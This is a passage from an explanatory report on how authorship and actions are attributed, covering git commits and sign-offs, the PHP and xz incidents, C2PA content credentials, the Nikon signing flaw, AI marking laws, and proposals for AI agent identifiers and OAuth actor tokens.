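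Torvalds had no objection to a tool that puts someone else's name in the author field, which exists to give credit. But he wrote that a false name in the committer field was "lying", and he asked Ryabitsev, who also maintains b4, to make sure that the tool never did it again. Git does not enforce the distinction. Torvalds could recognise the copies because he had the originals. A stranger who had downloaded only Cook's repository would have seen a consistent history with Torvalds's name throughout. The hashes also didn't show who had made the copies or why. The developers needed a private log to find that out, and Cook chose to share it.

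### Git blame

Programmers often want to know who wrote a particular line of code, especially when it contains a mistake. The command git blame shows the commit, author and date of the last change to each line, even if only the spacing changed.

This causes trouble when someone reformats a file. Suppose the association keeps one rule per line, and Dev indents all three by two spaces. Git blame now lists Dev as the author of every rule. A resident who wants to dispute the rule about dogs will go to Dev, who only changed its indentation. Software projects cause the same problem on a large scale when they adopt automatic formatting tools and reformat thousands of files in a single commit.

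Git has several options for finding who wrote a line that was later reformatted or moved. One makes git blame ignore changes in spacing, and others look for lines moved or copied from elsewhere. Since 2019, a project has been able to give git blame a list of commits to skip. The command then tries to match each line those commits changed with an older version and credits the earlier author. This depends on someone maintaining the list, and on nobody including a real change in a commit that supposedly only reformats. The older commits remain in the history, so a reader can also run git blame from just before the reformatting.

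Even when git blame names the correct author of a line, that person may not have caused the problem. If a programmer changes one function and breaks another that depends on it, git blame still gives the author of the line that now fails.

### The sign-off line

Linux developers began recording who had vouched for a change a year before git existed. In 2003 the software company SCO started claiming that Linux contained code it owned. To refute such claims, developers had to search mailing lists going back to 1992. *Explicitly documenting patch submission* (Torvalds, May 2004) proposed a simpler way to show where code had come from. Anyone who wrote or passed on a patch (a proposed change sent by email) would add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to the end of its description.

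The line has a legal meaning, which a short text called the Developer's Certificate of Origin sets out. A person who signs off certifies one of three things:

- They wrote the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open source licence.
- They based it on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it.
- They received it from someone who had certified one of these points, and passed it on unmodified.

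In the current version, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* reproduces, signers also agree that the record, including their personal information, will stay public indefinitely.

Further sign-offs have to follow the patch's actual route from its author through the maintainers to Torvalds. He wanted the full route because he usually knew only the person who had sent him the patch, who in turn knew the previous sender. When a bug appeared, he also preferred to see a maintainer's name, since the original author might no longer be active. The sign-offs resemble a delegation chain in which each person is responsible for one step. Projects use similar lines to credit co-authors, and some of those lines now name AI tools.

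A sign-off is ordinary text that git adds if the developer asks, not a digital signature. Torvalds said of sign-offs in 2004: "This is not about proving authorship - it's about documenting the process."

Linux kernel developers do not accept anonymous contributions, but they have never strictly required legal names. Their rules for sign-offs used to specify a "real name" and now specify "a known identity". In the note accompanying that change, Torvalds (2023) explained that a sign-off had to be something the developers "could check back with" and that they had always accepted nicknames. According to a proposal to make the same change in QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, the project almost certainly had pseudonymous contributors already.

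### The Minnesota patches

A sign-off is of little use if nobody can find the person who made it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux developers four patches under invented identities, without telling them about the experiment, to test whether reviewers would catch planted vulnerabilities. To submit the patches, the researchers also had to agree to the certificate of origin under the invented names.

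Reviewers rejected three of the patches, according to *Trust and the Linux kernel*, the slides of a 2022 talk by Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. They accepted the fourth, which was harmless because its author had misunderstood the code and accidentally written a correct change. Kroah-Hartman (2021) still removed it in April 2021, saying the project "can not knowingly accept anonymous contributions". The researchers accidentally sent a fifth patch, which they meant as a real improvement, from the computer they had set up for the experiment. The sender's name was James Bond, and the maintainers ignored it.

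The dispute became public that April, after a series of poor patches from the university made developers suspect a second experiment. Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject submissions from the university until the matter was settled, and 95 developers re-examined 435 earlier commits by its members. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed new fixes, and 25 had already been fixed by later commits. The suspension applied to everyone at the university because that was the quickest way to limit the risk, as it was when Wikipedia blocked the Church of Scientology's addresses.

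The experimenters had used Gmail instead of university addresses, which would have made them easy to find. The audit missed a Gmail address that a visiting student had used to send four patches. The developers learned of it only from the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

The reviewers handled the code well, although Kroah-Hartman also wrote "We got lucky". The sign-offs failed because they were legal promises made in the names of people who did not exist.

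### The forged PHP commits

Anyone can type a false name into a commit, but the server that holds a project's shared repository controls who may upload, or "push", commits to it. The commit does not record who pushed it. That information is in the server's logs, if the server keeps any.

In March 2021 an attacker pushed two malicious commits to the repository of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. One listed the project's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, as its author, and the other listed Nikita Popov, a leading developer. The commit messages described the change as a typo fix, according to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021). The code would actually have let an outsider run commands on any website that installed it. Other developers caught it before release.

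Popov first withdrew Lerdorf's access, but later realized that this made little sense, since anyone with permission to push could have typed Lerdorf's name. He then searched the log of the software that managed pushes and found entries for the commits on either side but none for the two forgeries. In his first announcement, *Changes to Git commit workflow*, Nikita Popov (2021) therefore suspected a break-in at the server itself. The project abandoned the server and moved to GitHub, the largest git hosting site, where members had to use two-factor authentication.

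About a week later Popov withdrew this explanation. He had not known that the server also accepted pushes by a second route, protected only by a username and password. A separate log for that route showed that someone had pushed the first commit while logged in as Lerdorf. Some twelve hours later the attacker tried three wrong usernames for Popov, then found the right one and got in. Popov thought a leak of the project's user database might explain this, though he had no specific evidence of one.

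The attacker had therefore used both men's accounts as well as their names. A program comparing the name on each commit with the account that pushed it would have found no mismatch.

### Signed commits and the "Verified" mark

Since 2012, developers have been able to use a private key to add a digital signature to a git commit, and a stolen password is not enough to forge one. The signature also covers the parent commit's hash, so nobody can alter the earlier history without invalidating it. PHP's attacker could type Popov's name but could not have produced his signature without his key. Signatures would have stopped the attack only if PHP had refused unsigned commits, which many projects accept.

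Readers also need to know which key belongs to whom. GitHub has handled this since 2016 with a "Verified" mark. A developer uploads a public key to their GitHub account. GitHub then shows the mark beside a signed commit if the signature is valid for that key and the committer's email address is one that the account holder has confirmed.

GitHub's "Verified" mark applies to a commit's committer, who may not be its author. Ana can write a commit that lists Ben as the author, sign it with her own key, and normally get a "Verified" mark next to his name. If Ben turns on a stricter setting, the mark on such commits changes to "Partially verified". GitHub uses its own key to sign changes that people make through its website, so the mark on those commits shows only that someone had logged in to the account.

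GitHub does not ordinarily check an account holder's identity, so a pseudonymous developer can get the "Verified" mark as easily as anyone else. An AI agent with access to its owner's signing key can also get it.

### Sigstore and transparency logs

Signing keys are a burden to look after. A developer has to keep one secret for years, and if a thief copies it, the thief's signatures are indistinguishable from the developer's own. Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation announced in 2021 with Google, Red Hat and Purdue University, replaces these keys with ones that last a few minutes. Signing a commit or a software release works like this:

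1. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. The login service gives the signing software a token that confirms the developer's email address.
2. The software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certification authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the email address for ten minutes.
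4. The software signs the data and sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of the data to a public log, which adds the time.
5. The software discards the private key.

The certificate will have expired by the time someone checks the signature a year later, but the log entry shows that the developer signed during the ten minutes when it was valid. A thief who breaks into the developer's computer the day after signing won't find the signing key there.

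The arrangement depends on the log, since anyone who could rewrite it could backdate a signature. Sigstore therefore uses a transparency log, a public log that its operator can add to but cannot silently change. In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two and then one, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker combines these with the hash of entry 3 and should get the published root. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

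A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered. If the operator changes entry 3, the root changes too, and anyone who kept the old root can tell. A dishonest operator might still show different logs to Ana and Ben, so independent observers have to compare the roots they receive. Some proposals for recording AI agents' actions use the same kind of log.

Sigstore moves much of the trust from the developer's key to the login. An attacker who takes over Ana's Google account can get a valid certificate in her name, but using it leaves an entry in a public log, where Ana will find it if she monitors the log. If the attacker had stolen a traditional signing key instead, she might never learn of the forgery. Ana gives up some privacy by using Sigstore, because her email address stays in the log permanently.

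A certificate can also identify an automated process instead of a person. If a project's build system signs a release, the certificate can record the source repository and commit. Users can then check that the program they download was built from the project's published code.

### The xz backdoor

These methods all help establish that a contributor is the same one as before, but they do not protect against someone who was hostile from the start. The clearest example is xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. In 2022 several people whom nobody seemed to know complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to accept more help. They were probably part of the same scheme. By 2023 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer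 and was publishing releases.

The February 2024 release contained a backdoor that let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in to computers remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most organisations run.

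Jia Tan pushed commits from Jia Tan's own account and signed releases with Jia Tan's own key, without a forged name or stolen password. After more than two years of regular work, the name would probably have passed the kernel's test of a "known identity". A known identity gives developers someone to contact when a patch causes trouble, but in this case that person would have been the attacker.

Comparing the release archive with the git repository could have raised suspicion, but hardly anyone did. The malicious program was in the repository, disguised as test data, while the script that activated it was only in the release archive, from which many Linux distributions build their software. A signed record from an automated build system would have made the mismatch easier to spot. Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository too in response, but other developers might then have read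 it in the public history.

Git is much better evidence of what changed, and in what order, than of who changed it. Once Freund had published his findings, developers could quickly list what the account had contributed to xz and other projects and check it for further damage, but public investigations did not identify the person or group behind the account. Analysts studied the time zones in the commits, most of which were eight hours ahead of Greenwich and a few of which matched Eastern Europe. The attacker's computer had also supplied the time zones, so they could be false. The hashes fix the order of the commits and show only that the time zones have not changed since the commits entered the history, not that they were accurate.

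## Content credentials for images, video and text, 2019 to 2026

Content credentials are signed records of where a picture, video or document came from and how people have changed it, stored inside the file itself. Git can keep a file's history in the repository where developers get the file, but a photograph may pass from a phone to a chat group to a news site, so its history has to travel with it. Adobe, *The New York Times* and Twitter announced a joint project on this problem in November 2019. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, three other technology companies and the BBC founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Many makers of cameras, editing software and AI image generators now follow its standard.

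Git takes names from the developer's own settings. Under C2PA, a company signs the record, which makes it much harder to forge. The record usually identifies a product but not the person who used it.

### How a file carries its history

In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, an assertion is a single statement about a file, for example that a certain program cropped it. The software that writes the record gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which is normally stored inside the file.

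One assertion ties the manifest to the picture with a hash of the file's bytes, excluding the manifest itself. If Dev moves the manifest from one photo to another, the hash won't match the second photo. If he rewrites an assertion, it will no longer match the hash in the claim, and he can't repair the claim without the signer's private key.

Dev could still sign with his own key in a camera maker's name. Checking programs therefore use a trust list of the certification authorities that C2PA has accepted to certify makers of cameras and software. If Dev signs with a certificate he made himself, the program will find his record intact but warn that the signer is unknown.

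Suppose the residents' association wants a picture of its courtyard for a leaflet. Ana takes one with a camera that supports C2PA. Ben crops and brightens it in an editing program. Chloe has an AI tool replace a rubbish skip in the picture with a flower bed.

| Step | Actions in the new manifest | Source type | Software agent | Signer | Earlier picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the photo | Created | Digital capture | The camera's own software | Camera maker | None |
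| Ben edits it | Opened, cropped, colours adjusted | None added | The editing program | Maker of the editing program | Ana's photo |
| Chloe adds the flower bed | Opened, edited | Composite with AI-generated material | The AI tool | Company behind the AI tool | Ben's version |

At each step the software adds a manifest and keeps the older ones. The new manifest lists the earlier picture as an "ingredient" and includes a hash of its manifest, much as a git commit contains the hash of its parent. Someone who receives only the finished picture can read back through all three steps. If the location in Ana's manifest reveals where she lives, a later program may remove it, but it must record the removal and may not remove the list of actions.

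Two of the columns show the use of AI. The source type uses a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. It has one term for pictures generated entirely by a trained model and another for mixtures such as Chloe's. The software agent field names the program that carried out an action, which can be any photo editor, not only an AI system. When it names an AI system, it typically gives a product and perhaps a version, which is not enough to identify the instance that did the work.

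The source type doesn't show how much the AI changed, so a photograph of a courtyard with an added flower bed and one of a politician with a new face are both recorded as composites. In 2024 Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" if their metadata listed AI tools. Photographers complained when the label appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

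### Signing for the author

Ana, Ben and Chloe are not named in their picture's history. According to C2PA's specification, the software signs "on behalf of the signer", and the signer is usually the company that makes the device or program. This is enough for a newspaper checking whether the courtyard photo came from a camera. A resident who wants to know who removed the skip can identify only the company behind the AI tool. That company may have a log of which customer account made the request, but the log is not attached to the picture.

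People and organisations who want their names in the record can add an identity assertion, which Creator Assertions defines in a separate specification, *Identity Assertion*. It contains hashes of other assertions in the manifest and the identity credential holder's signature over those hashes. Ana could use one to put her name to the photo, and a news agency could use one to show that it had published the photo. The credential holder may also be an intermediary that has checked Ana's identity and signs to confirm it.

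Readers have to judge the identity assertion separately from the company's signature. They may trust the camera maker to confirm that Ana's picture came from a camera, but the company does not know who pressed the button, so they must also decide whether to trust whoever vouched for her name. The assertion is optional, so photographers who would be in danger if their pictures identified them can leave it out.

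Creator Assertions calls the link between the named person and the content "non-repudiable". That seems too strong, because an AI agent with access to Ana's credential could use it without her knowledge, as with any other signing key.

### The Nikon Z6III

The best-known failure of a C2PA camera involved Nikon's Z6III. Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera in 2025 with firmware version 2.00, partly to protect people from the effects of falsified images. By early September a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken, without stealing a key or exploiting a weakness in the cryptography.

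He had two Z6IIIs and turned on signing in only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains what he did:

1. With the camera that did not sign, he photographed a graphic he had made in Photoshop, which read "Hacked by Horshack!", and saved it as a raw file.
2. He moved the memory card to the signing camera.
3. He selected the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots in one picture, and chose the raw file as the first exposure.
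4. The camera produced a combined picture showing his graphic and signed it as its own.

This was still a photo of a screen. As he told Nikon Rumors (*Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*), Horshack then wrote a program that converts an ordinary image into Nikon's raw format, and inserted the result into a raw file from the camera that did not sign. This got him a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image.

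The signature correctly identified the camera. But the camera's software had not checked that the data came from the camera's own sensor, although anyone who saw the credential would assume it had.

Nikon suspended the service that issued certificates, but PetaPixel pointed out that cameras that already had certificates could continue to sign. Nikon also announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Honest photographers could then no longer use those certificates to authenticate their pictures. Nikon could not have avoided this by revoking only the certificates used after a certain date, because the cameras had had the flaw since they began signing.

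Other checking websites still accepted the fakes after the revocation, heise online's *Photo news* reported. Revocation does not alter pictures already in circulation, so it works only if the checking program looks up whether the certificate is still valid. Nikon does not control other companies' checking programs.

### What happens when people upload a file

Ordinary uploads destroy far more credentials than attackers do. Social media platforms usually compress and resize pictures, which changes the file's bytes, so the hash in the old manifest would no longer match even if the platform copied the manifest across. To preserve the history, the platform has to write and sign a new manifest that lists the uploaded picture as an ingredient, but many platforms discard the metadata instead.

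In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. The newspaper reported that only YouTube told viewers the video was not real. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, also found serious gaps in labeling in a larger test in March 2026. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms, all of which had promised to label AI content.

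| Platform | Share of AI content with a label |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images, or 14% |

The results also depended on which company's tool made the content. IPTC (2026) noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI. So platforms can label content when they support the marks its generator uses.

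These figures measure the labels that users see, not whether credentials survive. A platform can read a manifest, display "AI-generated" and then discard the manifest, so the next person who downloads the picture has nothing to check. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator after its earlier audit that many platforms read C2PA data but that "display on platforms is inconsistent". The March test was also fairly easy, since all the content came from three large companies that support marking, whereas someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that adds no marks.

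### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can reconnect a picture with a manifest it has lost. A watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture, too faint to see, that can encode a number and survive compression and resizing. If Chloe's picture loses its manifest on the way to a news site, a checker can read the number and use it to find a copy of the manifest in an online database. A fingerprint leaves the picture unchanged. Software computes a short description of what the picture looks like and searches a database for a close match. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint should stay nearly the same when someone makes the picture smaller.

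*Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies, describes signed metadata combined with a watermark and a fingerprint as "durable" content credentials. All three depend on someone keeping the manifest and running a database that outsiders can search.

Each technique also has weaknesses. An attacker can damage a watermark by adding noise or by having an AI model redraw the picture, and may be able to copy a watermark from a genuine photo onto a fake. Fingerprinting can confuse similar photos taken by two photographers standing side by side. A record recovered by either method describes the original file, so it won't include changes made after the picture lost its manifest. A person has to compare the two pictures to notice those changes.

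Text is harder to mark. A PDF can hold a manifest, but anyone who copies a paragraph out of it leaves the manifest behind. AI companies have therefore turned to watermarks in the choice of words. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key to split the candidates for each next word into two random-looking halves, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. A checker with the key measures the share of words that come from the favoured half, which should be about 50% in text without the watermark.

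The count means little in a short message. If 12 words out of 20 come from the favoured half, chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four. With 120 out of 200, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce at least that many only about three times in a thousand. Even so, a teacher who applied this test to 1,000 student-written essays of that length would wrongly suspect about three students.

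Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models. The watermark indicates how likely Claude is to have helped write a text. By design it carries no identifying information, and nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. It can therefore help identify the developer behind an action, but not the operator. A residents' association that received a threatening letter could learn that Claude had probably written it, but not who had asked for it. This protects ordinary users, who may not want every email they write with AI to be traceable.

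### The rules in the EU and California

Marking AI content is now a legal duty in the European Union and California, and the dates have moved several times.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: Article 50 of the AI Act, with extra time to mark content from older systems. California: the AI Transparency Act |
| 30 September 2026 | California: amendments that extend the Act to smaller AI companies |
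| 2 December 2026 | EU: the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: duties for large online platforms |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: deadline for providers to make watermark detection interoperable |
| 1 January 2028 | California: duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, which the Act calls deployers. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial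 responsibility for it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave older systems four extra months, which ended on 2 December. Providers that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, gives companies a practical way to comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that no single marking technique yet meets all the legal requirements, so the code calls for at least two layers on most content, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata layer. In July the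 Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. However, following it does not prove that a company has complied, and under the Omnibus such codes have "limited legal effect".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also explain how it reads Article 50. Another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), notes that the final version has a much longer section on AI agents. Under that section, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Developers must build in the first disclosure wherever the agent is reasonably likely to deal directly with a person. The second would improve attribution because it names the operator or person behind the agent, whom a content credential usually leaves out. However, it has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50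 itself only requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

The same guidelines exempt several kinds of output from marking, including source code, short texts and anything one machine sends to another. These exemptions make sense for a rule meant to stop synthetic media from deceiving people, but they cover much of what AI agents produce.

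The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* covers images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026, and a further amendment, SB 1000, took effect as soon as it became law on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the amended Act, which now applies to any AI system publicly accessible in the state, rather than only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must, as far as is technically feasible, embed a hidden disclosure containing the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking whether their own system made or altered a piece of content.

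The identifier might let a provider match a picture to one request in its logs, if it keeps them. The public won't learn who made the request, because the checking tool is generally barred from revealing personal information without that person's consent. From January, under the 2025 amendment, large platforms will also have to check uploads for provenance data and must not knowingly remove it. That would address the losses in the Indicator audit more directly than the EU rules, which put the main duties on AI providers and deployers. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, according to TechInformed.

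### From files to actions

A content credential needs an object to describe. When the sub-agent in the residents' association deleted the paragraph about cheques, it left no file that could carry a manifest. A payment consists of entries in the banks' own books. A message contains text, but the recipient can quote half of it. The EU code's threshold for watermarking text is 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so many messages would have no mark.

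The agent's software could sign a statement that the agent had deleted the paragraph, but the document service would have to store that statement, and a member reading the shortened rules would have no reason to look for it. The statement would also be only as reliable as the software's own check on what had happened, as with the Nikon's signature. If the agent makes a poster for the association, content credentials work as they would for a person using the same tools. The poster's manifest would list the image generator, but probably not the agent that called it.

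Some parts of the content credential system are also useful for attributing actions. Any scheme in which agents sign their actions will need a list of trusted signers and someone to decide who gets on it. C2PA can base that decision on products, because a camera model behaves much the same in everyone's hands. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and the tools it can use, so approving the company that makes it is weaker evidence of what any one copy will do.

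Agents will also need revocable credentials, and the Nikon case suggests two difficulties. First, anyone who relies on a credential has to check each time that it is still valid. Second, giving each agent its own credential normally lets an operator switch off one without disturbing the rest, but this helps little when they all run the same faulty software. Nikon had to revoke all its certificates, even though customers had installed them on their own cameras.

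A missing credential doesn't show who made a picture, and the same is true of actions. An edit without an agent's signature could come from a person, from an agent whose operator never set up signing, or from one whose operator wanted it to pass for human. A missing signature is informative only where the rules require everyone to sign. A software project can reject unsigned commits without knowing who sent them, but a public wiki that lets anyone edit would shut out most of its human editors if it did the same.

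## Proposals to give AI agents identifiers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers and standards groups have proposed labelling agents' actions as well as the files they produce. Each agent would present an identifier to the services it uses. Most proposals reuse signatures, certificates and login tokens. They differ mainly in what the identifier refers to and who vouches for it.

### The proposals of 2024

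*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could be as simple as an extra line in a web request. It might show only that some agent was involved, or point to a particular one. It would be linked to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the instance's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If several people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

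*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. It compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. User accounts and API keys don't reliably identify a single agent, because all of a person's agents may share them, and a key for one service doesn't identify the agent at another.

"IDs for AI Systems" (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID. The ID consists of an identifier, which is a string unique to that instance, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone decide how to deal with it. The paper suggests starting with three attributes: the developer's documentation of the system, a record of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

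The links between instances would help most with attribution. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several companies to place them. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. Investigators can then follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead trace network addresses through internet providers, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

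They define an instance as one user's history of interaction with a system, roughly a chat session. They also had to decide when an instance needs a new ID, because software is easy to copy and combine.

| Event | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | Keep the old ID |
| A user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both | Give each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
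| Software combines two instances into a third | Give the third a new ID, linked to both |
| A customer trains the model further on their own data | Change the part of the ID that names the system, and link it to the old one |
| The company switches to a different model | Change the part of the ID that names the system |

A user can avoid the links by pasting an old session into a new one. The company also can't see a combination that a user assembles on their own computer.

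The agent platform, the company that runs agents for its users, is the natural issuer of IDs because it already sees all of the agents' inputs and outputs. Anyone who receives an ID has to check that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer created it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures handle the first two checks. The third is harder because an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID to each output, much as C2PA ties a manifest to a picture.

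A genuine ID may still contain wrong information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original documentation, so an ID linked to that document would have passed every check despite being out of date.

Users gain little from giving their agents IDs, so Chan and colleagues expect the pressure to adopt them to come from governments that investigate fraud, services that want to keep out malfunctioning agents, and businesses that deal with other people's agents. They would introduce IDs first for large payments and for services through which agents can contact people. They recommend only limited experiments, in which a service might slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. They also warn investigators not to rely on an ID alone, because a stolen one could lead them to accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge the system.

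### What counts as the same agent

An identifier is useful only if people agree on when two actions came from the same agent. Under the 2024 proposal, changing an agent's model changes part of its ID. By contrast, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a lasting combination of identity, memory and code that can move from a laptop to a server and switch to another model while its user still regards it as the same agent.

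Which view is better depends on what the investigator needs. An investigator checking whether an assistant has deleted things before needs an identifier that survives a change of model, while one who suspects that a new model caused the deletion needs to know exactly when the model changed. A record with a lasting identifier and a separate, dated entry for the model would meet both needs.

Arbel and colleagues point out that a person can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) alone, with the agent's standing instructions, or with both the instructions and the whole conversation. Afterwards, it may be unclear which version is the original. They propose counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. That may help a court, but a document service can't observe beliefs and desires in an incoming request.

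A system may also depart from its owner's announced rule for what counts as the same agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a way to test for this in any record system. Suppose an agent platform declares that an agent remains the same when its model changes, but its software issues a new identifier at every change. The log holds three records of one agent, *a* and *b* from before a model change and *c* from after it.

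- The declared rule puts all three together: {*a*, *b*, *c*}.
- The software separates them: {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}.

The pair (*b*, *c*) proves the mismatch, because the two records belong to the same agent under the declaration but to different agents in the software. An auditor can find every such pair by checking all the pairs in the log. Ordinary error checks could miss the problem, since each record is correct and consistent with the others. But a search for past incidents under the agent's current identifier will return nothing from before the change.

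Case's test detects only records that the software wrongly separates. A platform that declares every session a separate agent but logs all sessions under one identifier passes. This is a serious gap for AI agents because OAuth, a widely used login standard, tends to lump instances together.

OAuth lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. Each program registers once and receives a client identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that an agent platform registers as one program and runs many agents under the same client identifier. A service that receives their requests can't tell the agents apart, so if one agent causes damage, the service may have to block the whole platform to stop it.

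In November 2026, two groups from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, met in San Francisco to discuss this problem. One is responsible for OAuth, and the other works on identities for running programs. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that people in the field have not always been precise about whether they are identifying a piece of software or one instance of it. Minutes of an OAuth meeting in June already mention an instance identifier separate from a "class identifier" (IETF, 2026).

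Proposals to identify instances don't yet agree on what an instance is. *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* counts a copy of an agent started 90 seconds ago or a sub-agent, if it has its own key, but not a user session. Chan and colleagues' definition nearly equates an instance with a session. If one session runs on three machines in turn, it could get one ID under their 2024 proposal but might get three under a key-based scheme. McGuinness avoids this by having the platform assign an identifier that doesn't depend on the key.

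Some engineers think agents need few new standards. Minutes of the other group's June meeting (IETF, 2026) record the argument that "AI is software" and that agents are ordinary workloads, meaning running programs that need their own credentials. This seems right for logging in, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent.

### Tokens that name the agent and its user

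A token can name both the person who granted authority and the agent using it. The standard for this is an extension of OAuth from 2020, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, wrote before language-model agents were common. The agent's software sends a login server one token that represents the secretary and another that represents the agent. If the server agrees to the request, it can return a combined token. In simplified form, it looks like this:

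```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "document-service",
  "sub": "secretary",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-1" },
  "scope": "edit"
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) line names the person the agent is acting for, and the "act" (actor) line names the agent. The scope limits what the agent may do. Real tokens usually also include an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. This token lets the document service record that agent-1 made an edit for the secretary.

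The same standard allows impersonation. If the software sends only the secretary's token, the server may return this instead:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "document-service",
  "sub": "secretary",
  "scope": "edit"
}
```

The token no longer identifies the agent. Jones and colleagues write that an impersonator is "indistinguishable" from the person within the limits of the token. The login server may keep a private record of the exchange, and some servers add the client identifier, which would reveal the platform but not the particular agent. Otherwise, the document's history shows that the secretary edited it at 14:32. This can happen without a stolen password or a mistake, because the standard lets each server decide whether to name the actor.

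When agent-1 passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can exchange the token for a new one, in which the server places the earlier actor inside the current one:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "document-service",
  "sub": "secretary",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-1" }
  },
  "scope": "edit"
}
```

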